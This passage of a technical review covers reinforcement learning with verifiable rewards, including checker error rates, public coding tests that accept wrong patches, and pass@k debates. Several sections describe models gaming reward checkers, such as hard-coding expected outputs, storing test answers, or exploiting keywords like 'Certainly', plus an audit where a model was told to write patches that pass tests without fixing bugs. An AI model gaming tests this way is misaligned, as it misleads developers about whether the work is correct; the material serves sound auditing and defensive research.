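$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] = \text{FPR} + J\,c, \qquad J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

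If the policy is right with probability p, its average reward is FPR + Jp. Subtracting that baseline gives the expected advantage:

$$(\text{FPR} + J\,c) - (\text{FPR} + J\,p) = J\,(c - p)$$

A perfect checker would give c − p, so random errors multiply the expected signal by J. The separate false-positive term cancels because it adds the same amount to the expected reward of every attempt.

A test suite that accepts 95% of correct programs and 15% of incorrect ones has J = 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. If a quarter of the model's programs are correct, the average reward is 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.35. The expected advantage is then 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60 for a correct program and 0.15 − 0.35 = −0.20 for an incorrect one. With a perfect checker these would be 0.75 and −0.25, so both are 80% as large as they should be. Almost a third of the rewarded programs are incorrect (0.1125 out of 0.35), but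 the average update still favours correct programs because they earn the reward more often.

The factor is exactly J only if training subtracts the group's mean reward and does nothing else. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the checker's errors raise from 0.433 to 0.477 in this example. In a large group, the gap between right and wrong attempts therefore falls to 73% of what it would be without those errors.

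### Above and below zero

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how J affects a whole training run. They treat the model as choosing among a few recurring ways to answer a prompt, some right and some wrong, and calculate how GRPO shifts the probabilities. When J is above zero, the probability of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero. At exactly zero, the checker's verdicts carry no information and the policy drifts. Below zero, wrong answers receive more reward on average than right ones and eventually come to dominate the model's output. As long as J is positive, checker errors slow learning without changing the end result, so a J of 0.5 means roughly twice as many steps as an error-free checker would need.

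To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They used unit tests to get the true verdicts, then flipped verdicts at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, with eight attempts per prompt and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

| Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | J | Solved after training |
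|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicted whether the model improved or got worse, and even a slightly negative value nearly destroyed its ability to solve the problems. The claim that noisy runs eventually reach the same result as the clean one is less secure, because none of them caught up in the time allowed. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar gap on grade-school maths persisted with more compute. However, the extra compute went into more attempts per prompt, while the claim is about what happens after enough training steps.

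The two studies also differ on which error is worse. In the Python experiment, false positives did more damage at J = 0.3, whereas Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that accuracy fell faster with false negatives. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain part of this difference. For the same J, it leaves a stronger signal under false negatives than under false positives when fewer than half the model's attempts succeed, and a weaker one when more than half do. The Python model started at 12.8%, and models usually do much better than that on grade-school maths.

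### Mistakes that repeat

Random errors in the checker's verdicts average out because a wrong program that is rewarded once may be rejected the next time, whereas a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time.

Suppose the 15% of wrong programs that pass in the earlier example are all the version of `fib` with three stored answers, which always passes, and the tests reject every other wrong program. J is still 0.80, but the expected advantages are now 0.60 for a right program, 0.65 for the stored answers and −0.35 for everything else. The stored answers score slightly higher than a correct program because the tests sometimes reject the correct one. As training removes the other wrong programs, the share of wrong programs that pass rises from 15% towards 100%, and J falls from 0.80 towards −0.05 even though the checker has not changed.

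Experiments with random errors have mostly found mild effects. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and redrew the errors during training. Average validation reward stayed within one point of the clean runs at noise rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%, though the confidence intervals include larger losses. Tolerance varies between models. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping the verdicts on 40% of maths questions lowered one Qwen model's score by about four points, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4.

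In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random checker errors with repeated ones. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals. A checker with a planted error supplied the reward, while an exact version tracked true accuracy.

| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flips some verdicts at random | Slower learning, usually to a similar final level |
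| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning |
| Rejects every answer in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stalls below the clean run |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the clean run |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

Models could recover from repeated false negatives by finding another way to express a right answer. Qwen, for example, switched to Chinese when the checker rejected English. Repeated false positives did lasting harm, and the amount depended on the behaviour they reinforced. A model could write "Certainly" before correct working, but "python" led it to write code and invent the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for clean training.

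The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. One comparison used two versions of the checker, one that accepted nearby answers on both sides of the right value and one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided version accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but training with it ended worse, especially for OLMo. A developer therefore needs to know which wrong answers the checker accepts as well as how many.

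### Public coding tasks that accept wrong patches

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for repeated false positives in public coding tasks. The main sample was 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, each with tests and a correct fix. For each task, Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the report, the tests that the fix had to pass and the start of the correct fix, and had it write up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran the patches and compared each passing patch with the correct fix, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the correct fix.

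Patches passed on 14 tasks, but on three of those the only passing patches were the correct fix, in some cases lightly reworded. That left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%. The first version of the paper, in June 2026, did not check for this and reported 28.6%. One wrong patch replaced a conversion with the exact text the test expected, whatever the input. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, the rate averaged 57.8% over three runs, so it depends on the attacker's capability as well as on the tests.

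A patch can also behave differently without being wrong. If only inputs described in the bug report count, the two rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8%. The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 software projects. In the R2E-Gym training set, between 2 and 4 of 16 usable tasks were hackable.

An attacker told to cheat shows what the tests permit, which may be far more than models do in ordinary use. Rajan therefore also examined 873 patches from the data used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model. All had been selected because they passed their tests. On a case described in the bug report, 19.4% behaved differently from the correct fix, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong. The share judged wrong was 5.4% in R2E-Gym's released data and 2.3% in an NVIDIA dataset. No person checked these judgments. The patches were SFT examples, so weak tests can also let wrong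 patches into SFT data when developers use those tests to select it.

Repairing the tests was harder than finding the gaps in them. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the wrong patches, but of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the correct fix. Some imported code from the wrong place, and one asserted the opposite of the behavior described in the function's documentation. Using these tests would have replaced false positives with false negatives. When another model judged an unfiltered set of repairs, it reported that they had fixed seven of eight hackable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one.

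### Training on a leaky test suite

Rajan's audit does not show what happens when a model trains against such tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this on MBPP in a preregistered experiment, with the main comparison and its criterion fixed before seeing the results. One group of runs, or arm, rewarded programs for passing MBPP's original tests, about three per task. The other instead used the roughly 105 extra tests per task from MBPP+. The arms were otherwise identical, each training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 tasks for 400 steps, using GRPO with eight attempts per task and five random seeds. Zhang then scored both arms with extra tests on 292 held-out tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval.

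The arm with the extra tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. This comfortably met the preregistered criterion, which was that the arm with the original tests should finish less than 1.5 points behind. But 1.5 points was a generous margin, because both arms improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval. A loss of 0.7 points, near the upper end of the interval, would be about a third of the gain.

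During training, however, the arm with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward, because about 15% of its rewarded programs would have failed the extra tests. Zhang classified all 2,821 of these programs under written rules and confirmed 47.57% as wrong, with an interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. Most of the others failed because of other problems, such as extra tests that rejected correct code, inputs that the task did not allow, or time limits. The confirmed share was 68.84% at first and fell as Zhang found more of these problems, so a stricter test suite is not necessarily reliable.

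The false positives did not multiply as they had in the arithmetic experiments. Their share of rewarded programs was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change too small to distinguish from none. This is probably because they had no simple trick in common. One keyword worked on every arithmetic prompt, while the mistakes that got past MBPP's tests were specific to particular tasks. On the task with the most false positives, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong differed from one another. Untrained models already made most of the characteristic mistakes, so training didn't have to teach them. Within a group, a wrong program that passes gets the same advantage as a right one, so GRPO does not reinforce it more strongly.

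Zhang repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Llama 3.2 1B, and confirmed that 45.37% and 62.78% of the falsely rewarded programs, respectively, were wrong. New 800-step runs with both models also showed no growth in false positives, though a moderate rise could easily have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

All of these models are tiny by current standards, the programs are short, and even the longer runs used the same 250 training tasks. A larger model could find shortcuts that these models never sampled, and a long software task has more possible shortcuts. The experiment supports only the conclusion that MBPP's weak tests did little measurable harm to small models in short runs.

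### An audit to run before training

Zhang's most useful result for developers is that a small audit before training predicted which tasks would later produce false rewards. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with later false rewards. On tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

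A developer can combine that audit with the other methods in this order:

1. Record the checker's version and settings, then run every reference answer through it. A rejected reference means that the reference, the checker or the set-up is broken. Count crashes and timeouts separately from rejections, because they need different repairs.

2. Rewrite the references, as Xin did. Add a period, a line break or an equivalent fraction, and any rejection is a false negative. Then add 1 to numerical answers of different sizes, and any acceptance is a false positive. Nobody has to label anything, because the rewrite determines the right verdict.

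3. Attack the checker with outputs that are wrong by design, a technique called fuzzing. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, runs each output through a loose checker and a strict one and inspects the cases that only the loose one accepts. For code, these outputs include programs that store the visible tests' answers, print the expected result instead of returning it, or never stop. Ray's deliberately flawed code checker accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. Ignoring printed output cut that to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero. Include unusual but correct outputs as well, because a strict checker may simply understand fewer formats.

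4. Sample at least 16 attempts per task from the model that is about to train, and score them with both the planned checker and a stronger one, such as a much larger test suite. Read a sample of the disagreements to find out which checker was wrong.

5. Calculate J, and keep the results for each task. If the planned checker accepts 95 of 100 right programs and 45 of 300 wrong ones, J is 0.80, give or take about 0.06. A value near or below zero rules the checker out, but a high value doesn't clear it, because a few tasks may account for most of the errors. Small samples can also mislead. A task with four accepted programs, all of them right, could still have a true false-positive share as high as 60%.

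6. Repair the worst tasks first. In Zhang's experiment, 18 of the 250 test suites accounted for about half of the false positives. Keep a new test only if the correct solution passes it and the wrong program fails it when both actually run. Drop any task that nobody can repair.

7. Set aside some tasks with the stronger checker for use during training, and repeat the comparison on the policy's new outputs every so often. If the planned checker's reward rises while the stronger checker's score stays flat or falls, stop the run and read the programs that only the planned checker accepts.

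## Getting enough successes to learn from

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a good answer only after the model has produced one. Trying out actions to find which ones earn reward is called exploration, and a language model does it by sampling. Because each token is a random draw, the model's attempts at a task differ, and training reinforces those that pass. Raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn, but the attempts still consist mostly of text that was already fairly probable under the model. At temperatures high enough to produce very unexpected programs, most of the programs are broken.

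The model therefore has to be able to solve some of the problems at the start of training. On the graph puzzles in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the smaller models, with 1.5 to 3 billion weights, solved none in 16 attempts each, so the team used only models with 7 and 8 billion. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard RLVR gets no signal from the problems that most need new ways of reasoning.

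### Starting with and without demonstrations

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1 from the same base model. For R1-Zero, it applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, which was possible because 15.6% of the base model's attempts on AIME 2024 were already correct. At that rate, 16 attempts include two or three successes on average, although the successes cluster on the easier problems. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of long, readable reasoning, some of them cleaned-up outputs from R1-Zero, before reinforcement learning.

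R1-Zero reached 77.9% on AIME 2024 without demonstrations, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%. Demonstrations were not necessary for high accuracy on competition maths, and their main benefit was reasoning that people could follow. But the comparison was not controlled, because R1 also went through a second round of SFT and more reinforcement learning.

Few base models are as strong as DeepSeek's. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that open-source projects in coding and visual reasoning usually start from models that have already had SFT on instructions, because reinforcement learning directly on a base model tends to be unstable and less effective. Sagtani and Garg's failed cold start fits this pattern.

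A warm start can also go on too long, because a model's attempts vary less the more closely it copies one author's habits. Yan and colleagues kept SFT short for their Dafny models for this reason.

### Choosing tasks by success rate

A developer can also change the tasks instead of the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment that grouped maths problems by how often a model solved them in eight attempts, then trained Qwen2.5-Math models on each group separately. Problems of medium difficulty helped most, easy ones gave smaller but steady gains, and those the model never solved helped least. Training on the easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full set, so including the hard problems reduced the gains.

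To find out why, the researchers trained the model on one problem at a time, using ten from each group. Some hard problems improved the model, while others lowered its accuracy below where it started. On the harmful ones, the model could often earn the reward with a shortcut. On one geometry problem, it did so by writing only the answer, 40.

Rare successes are more likely to be flukes. Suppose a model reasons its way to the right answer once in 1,000 attempts and guesses it once in 100. About ten of every eleven rewards then go to guesses, and GRPO gives a lone success in a group of eight an advantage of +2.65, whether or not it was a guess. A program that must pass many tests is much harder to guess, so this problem is probably worse in maths than in code.

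Success rates also change as the model learns. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 maths problems for 20 passes through the data. Problems it solved at least seven times out of eight made up 16.0% of the training weight early on and 64.3% by the end. If problems were selected only at the start, most of the later training would therefore go to problems the model had nearly mastered.

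### Completing half-written programs

Another option is to make a hard task easier by putting part of the solution in the prompt. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this for code in *StepCoder*. They observed that a program works only if the model gets every conditional statement right, so the chances of getting each one right multiply. If a model gets each of four conditions right 30% of the time, it writes the whole program correctly 0.8% of the time. Only about 6% of groups of eight attempts then contain a success. If the model has to write only the part after the third condition, it succeeds 30% of the time, and 94% of groups contain a success.

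At first, StepCoder shows the model the task description and all but the last part of a reference program. The model writes the rest, and the tests run on the combined program. Once the model's success rate on a task passes a threshold, the starting point moves earlier, until the model writes the whole program from the description alone. The starting points fall at conditional statements. A program with nine conditional statements has three stages, each adding three more for the model to write. The part taken from the reference has no effect on the update, so the model can finish the program differently from the reference.

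StepCoder's second component excludes from the update any code that the tests never ran. Dou and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, on a cleaned version of APPS and measured how often its first attempt passed the tests.

| Training | All test problems | Competition-level problems |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 29.2% | 3.6% |
| SFT on the reference programs | 29.8% | 6.4% |
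| PPO | 31.7% | 5.0% |
| PPO, ignoring code that never ran | 34.6% | 7.1% |
| PPO with the curriculum | 35.5% | 8.6% |
| PPO with both | 36.1% | 8.6% |

The curriculum added 3.8 points to plain PPO, but only 1.5 points when PPO already ignored unused code. All the competition-level scores are multiples of about 0.7 points, which suggests that there were around 140 test problems at that level. If so, PPO with the curriculum produced about five more correct programs on those problems than plain PPO.

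This method needs a reference program for every task, so it can't help a developer who turned to reinforcement learning because they had none. It makes better use of existing demonstrations. SFT on the same programs improved the model by only 0.6 points, though the released model had already been through a lot of SFT.

### Longer training and loss of variety

Training longer may let a model master easier tasks and then begin to succeed at harder ones, but the returns can fade quickly when the tasks stay the same. Between epochs 5 and 20, the average single-attempt accuracy of the model that Chen and colleagues trained rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% on two harder benchmarks, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

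The fall reflects a loss of variety. When several solutions to a problem are correct, the most probable one appears most often, earns the most reward and becomes even more probable. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) counted the different ways a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model began its answers to AIME problems. Reinforcement learning reduced the average number of different openings among 16 answers to the same problem from 15.6 to 3.2, and the trained model consistently began with "Alright, I have this problem".

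Researchers track this loss through entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. Some methods reward higher entropy directly. *DAPO* kept answers more varied by raising its upper clipping limit, which let unlikely tokens in successful answers gain probability faster. Chen and colleagues instead weakened the push towards answers that already succeed, using a version of REINFORCE that gives passing attempts only 30% of their usual weight. This slowed the loss but did not stop it. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, the model trained this way solved 74.6% within 256 attempts, compared with 68.7% for ordinary REINFORCE and 78.5% for the base model.

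Variety alone isn't enough, however. Rahman and colleagues found that a Llama model produced more varied answers than Qwen models throughout training, yet improved less on new problems. Many of Llama's correct answers came with reasoning that didn't support them.

### Whether the base model could already do it

Yue and colleagues argued that RLVR, as practised in 2025, taught models no fundamentally new reasoning. Their evidence was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A problem that the model solves with probability p contributes

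$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Yue and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR. On a single attempt, the trained models did better. As the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark. On Minerva, a set of university-level questions in maths and science, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than its trained version. They reported the same pattern in coding and visual reasoning.

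Both results can hold because pass@1 measures how often a single attempt succeeds, while pass@k measures the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises the success rate on one to 90% and lowers it on the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%. With 100 attempts per problem, though, the base model will almost certainly solve both and the trained model only one.

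They also found that the base model already assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's reasoning, so training seemed to have selected from solutions the base model already had. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did widen the range of problems a model could solve. On this view, a capable teacher's text can add something a checker can't.

In maths, pass@k can count a wrong argument as a success if it ends in the right number. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would get the right answer at least once on about 64% of problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had answered correctly. On grade-school maths, it had at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 problems. On AIME 2024, it had one for five of six, excluding a seventh, ambiguous case. This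 rules out guessing as the explanation for most of the successes they checked, but the AIME sample is very small.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replaced pass@k with a stricter measure that counts an attempt as a success only if its reasoning is also correct. Qwen2.5-32B caught up with the version trained from it in *DAPO* when both were scored by ordinary pass@k. The trained model stayed clearly ahead under the stricter measure on AIME 2024 and 2025, at every k up to 1,024, but showed little or no gain on three other benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning and might have favoured the trained model's more complete explanations, although the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand.

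Code gives a cleaner test because a wrong program rarely passes a whole test suite by luck, though some pass weak ones. Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with the distilled model it started from on six versions of the competitive-programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. The trained model had higher pass@k on most of them, even with many attempts. This contradicts the coding results of Yue and colleagues, who tested other models, so the crossover at high k seems to depend on the training recipe rather than being an inherent limit of RLVR.

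### Gains that the average hides

Chen and colleagues accept that pass@256 usually falls, but argue that the model may still have learned something new. If a model passes once in eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate 256 attempts will almost certainly include a success. More training on the problem can't raise its pass@256 but can still narrow the model's range of answers, which they call overtraining. In standard RLVR, the model learns mostly from problems where it succeeds at least once, so pass@256 can fall even while some new problems become solvable.

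To look for such gains, they followed 265 problems from three benchmarks that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of them at least once. By epoch 20 that number had fallen to 38, and the model could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

Luck could explain many of the gains. If training changed nothing, a single success in 512 attempts at a problem would be as likely to come in the 256 attempts after training as in the 256 before, so one new success is weak evidence of improvement. Five successes would all come after training only about 3% of the time. Of the 70 newly solved problems, 43 had a single success and only three had five or more. The losses are better established, since the base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times. Another 256 attempts from the base model would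 show how many "unsolvable" problems it solves by luck alone.

Their other experiment updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on harder benchmarks. GRPO gets no learning signal from such groups, so this version gave every failure a reward of −1, which lowered the probability of those wrong answers. This shifts probability to other answers, some of them correct. The gain may therefore come from wider sampling as much as from any new skill, and pass@256 can't separate the two.

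Bayesian Boundary Gating, a training method based on this idea, gives the most weight to problems with no successes in eight attempts, less to those with one to three, and none to the rest.

| Model | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
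| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The method keeps most of GRPO's accuracy but, unlike GRPO, doesn't reduce the range of problems the model can solve. There is little evidence that it extends that range. Its ten-point gain over the base model on AIME 2025 amounts to three of 30 problems in one training run, and on the other three benchmarks its pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's.

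These results also explain why findings about hard problems seem to conflict. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* found hard problems the least useful, but it measured ordinary accuracy and used GRPO, which gets no training signal when every attempt in a group fails.

Zhang and colleagues had the base model write each answer, but substituted the RL-trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of positions, yet single-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. At 256 attempts, the two models combined solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model alone solved 61.4%.

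So most of the accuracy that training added came from a small number of choices, and it didn't require the full loss of variety. Some of those choices were trivial, and just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. Still, an early choice affects everything after it, and the mixture's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's. The comparison also favors the mixture, because both models have to run at every token.

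### Old skills in new combinations

A model might learn to solve problems that it always failed before without learning anything new about any single step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* with four invented systems of algebra. In one, each value is a group of three letters, and the model adds two values position by position, counting A as 0 and wrapping round after Z, so ACZ plus BBC makes BDB.

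Wang and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO on 12,800 single operations, then tested them on 800 problems that chained two to five operations. Before training, the models had failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they reliably solved 22.6% of those problems, where "reliably" means a success rate of at least 12.5%. Their average success rate on the newly solvable problems was 60%, although training had included no chained problems.

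The jump occurs because the success rates of individual operations multiply. If a model gets each operation right 30% of the time, it completes five in a row 0.24% of the time, and at 70% per operation this rises to 17%. Measured accuracy on whole problems correlated with the product of the accuracies on their steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

Whether this is a new ability depends partly on how many attempts the base model is allowed. A success rate of 0.24% gives about a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, and about 92% in 1,024. Yue and colleagues sometimes used 1,024 attempts, and by that standard the problem would probably count as one the base model could already solve. No finite number of failures proves that a model can't solve a problem. For someone who uses the model, going from one success in 400 attempts to one in six is a real gain either way.

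SFT on correct single operations might also raise the accuracy of each step, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning is the only way to get this effect. The training in the experiment also made the Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some operations they had done well before.

### When a verdict can teach the steps

In that experiment, the checker judged single operations. Usually it judges only the end of a long chain, and the model has to work out which steps were good. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse when this is possible. They assume that the model already has the necessary skills and must learn which one to use at each step. For each skill and step, they define the task-advantage ratio:

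$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{the model uses the skill at this step})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{it does something else})}$$

They prove that, on average, training on successful attempts makes a skill more likely when ρ is above 1 and less likely when ρ is below 1. In the earlier Fibonacci example, the digit `2` has an infinite ratio because no other digit passes.

If at every step the right skill has a ratio of at least 1 + α and every wrong skill has a ratio below 1, the number of updates needed grows only with the square of the number of steps. These conditions hold when mistakes lower the chance of passing but don't always ruin the answer. If each mistake has probability λ of not ruining the answer, then α is at least (1 − λ)/λ, however long the solution is. At λ = 0.5, choosing the right skill at least doubles the chance of passing.

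Parity problems lack this structure. The input is a row of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a secret subset of them. A model that multiplies the wrong subset is still right half the time, and a correct choice about one number helps only if every other choice is also correct. If the model starts by choosing at random, α is 1/2^(d−1), or about two in a million for 20 numbers. The number of updates needed then grows exponentially with d.

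The ratio also depends on the model. In one of their examples, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. Writing 1, 1 always passes, while writing 2, 2 passes only if the prompt was 1, and nothing else passes. Let p be the model's probability of writing 1 at each step. If the first digit is 1, the model passes with probability p. If it is 2, the model passes with probability (1 − p)/2. The ratio for writing 1 is therefore

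$$\rho = \frac{2p}{1-p}$$

This is above 1 only if p is above 1/3. A model that starts at p = 0.5 learns to pass every time. One that starts at p = 0.2 learns to write 2, 2 and settles at a 50% pass rate, even though it already had the right skill. A warm start that moved p above 1/3 would change the final result as well as the speed of learning.

The theory assumes the model can retry each prompt until it passes, so it doesn't account for how many attempts a success takes. If a 20-step solution allows no mistakes and the model gets each step right half the time, the first success takes about a million attempts on average. A curriculum like StepCoder's reduces the number of attempts needed.

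### What a model needs before weak supervision

The starting model matters even more when rewards are scarce or unreliable. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on as few as eight problems, or with up to 90% of the reference answers wrong. They also trained models without reference answers, rewarding an attempt either for agreeing with the majority of the model's other attempts or for the model's own confidence.

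When trained on eight maths problems, the Llama model with 3 billion weights reached its maximum training reward after 55 updates, by which point it had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept improving for 302 updates and gained 29.7 points. Qwen models trained on maths and science maintained their performance with as many as 70% of the answers wrong, while Llama's performance fell at 50%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to pre-training, which for Qwen2.5-Math included an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text. Results on graph puzzles, which are rare in pre-training data, support this explanation, because Qwen tolerated wrong answers no better than Llama did on them.

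They then tried to repair Llama, starting with two copies of its 3-billion-parameter base model. They trained one copy on another 52 billion tokens of maths text, then used SFT on both copies with 43,500 problems, showing either full reasoning or only the final solution. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning with eight problems, with 70% wrong answers, or with majority voting.

The copy with both extra maths text and full reasoning examples did best in all three settings. The copy with only the extra text failed with eight problems and with majority voting, and made modest gains with wrong answers. The copy with only the reasoning examples made modest gains in the first two settings and no meaningful gain with wrong answers. So pre-training had a large effect, but the large gains required SFT on full reasoning.

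The full-reasoning examples contained about four times as many tokens as the short ones, which may explain some of their advantage. The repair was also tested on only one small model, and only on maths. Rahman and colleagues advise developers to watch for training reward that has levelled off while test accuracy stays flat, and then to put resources into pre-training and SFT instead of more reinforcement learning.

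## Learning from error messages as well as verdicts

When a compiler or test suite rejects a program, it usually reports which line failed and why. GRPO discards that text and keeps only a number. Take a function that should return the mean of the positive numbers in a list, or 0 if there are none:

```python
def mean_positive(xs):
    kept = [x for x in xs if x > 0]
    return sum(kept) / len(kept)
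```

On the list `[-2, -5]`, Python stops at the third line with `ZeroDivisionError: division by zero`. A programmer who read the message would add a check for an empty list. GRPO gives the attempt a reward of 0 and treats all its tokens alike, including those in the correct second line. The obligation-based scores of Ma and colleagues can differ between failed proofs, but they also reduce each attempt to a single number.

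Researchers have tried applying the penalty specifically to the faulty line, letting the model read the error message and try again, and measuring how the message changes the model's predictions at each token.

### Penalising the faulty line

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, sorted Python's errors by how precisely the message locates them. Division by zero, an undefined name or an index out of range counts against the reported line. A timeout or runaway recursion counts against the whole program. Bad indentation carries no extra penalty, because its cause is too hard to pin down. For an error on one line, the added loss is

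$$L_{\text{fine}} = 0.3 \cdot \frac{T}{E - S} \sum_{t=S}^{E} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, x)$$

where T is the program's length in tokens, and S and E mark the start and end of the faulty line. Minimising this loss makes that line less likely. The fraction concentrates the penalty, so in a 40-token program with a 10-token faulty line, each token on the line gets a weight of 1.2 instead of 0.3.

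RLTF combined these line penalties with a reward for the whole program, partial credit for tests passed, and ordinary SFT, which took half of the training steps. On the 5,000 APPS test problems, adding the line penalties raised the share that a 770-million-parameter CodeT5 model solved on the first attempt from 1.37% to 1.41%, a gain of two problems. With 1,000 attempts per problem, the share rose from 18.3% to 19.3%. Training reduced crashes more than wrong answers. The list of error types would need rewriting for any other programming language.

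The reported line is also only where the failure surfaced. In `mean_positive`, the mistake is the missing check before `return sum(kept) / len(kept)`, but the penalty falls on the return line, which a correct program could also contain.

In *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified bad lines by running tests on altered programs. A teacher model rewrote correct programs one line at a time, and they labelled a rewritten line bad if the program then failed its tests. A reward model trained on these labels scored each line of new programs, and pass rates were roughly 5% higher than with rewards for whole programs. The method relies on a learned reward model, which can be wrong in ways that a compiler can't.

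### Reading the message and trying again

In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.1 models up to three turns at each competitive-programming problem. If a program failed any of the public tests, the environment added the test results and error text to the conversation, and the model wrote a new version. The final program received a reward of +1 if it passed every test, including a private set, and −1 otherwise. Invalid code in any turn received a penalty of 0.2. PPO reinforced revisions that ended in a working program, but the reward didn't specify how the model should use error messages.

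The table shows the share of CodeContests test problems solved with three responses per problem, either as independent attempts or as successive turns with feedback.

| Model | Independent attempts | Turns with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| The same after RLEF | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| The same after RLEF | 30.3% | 40.1% |

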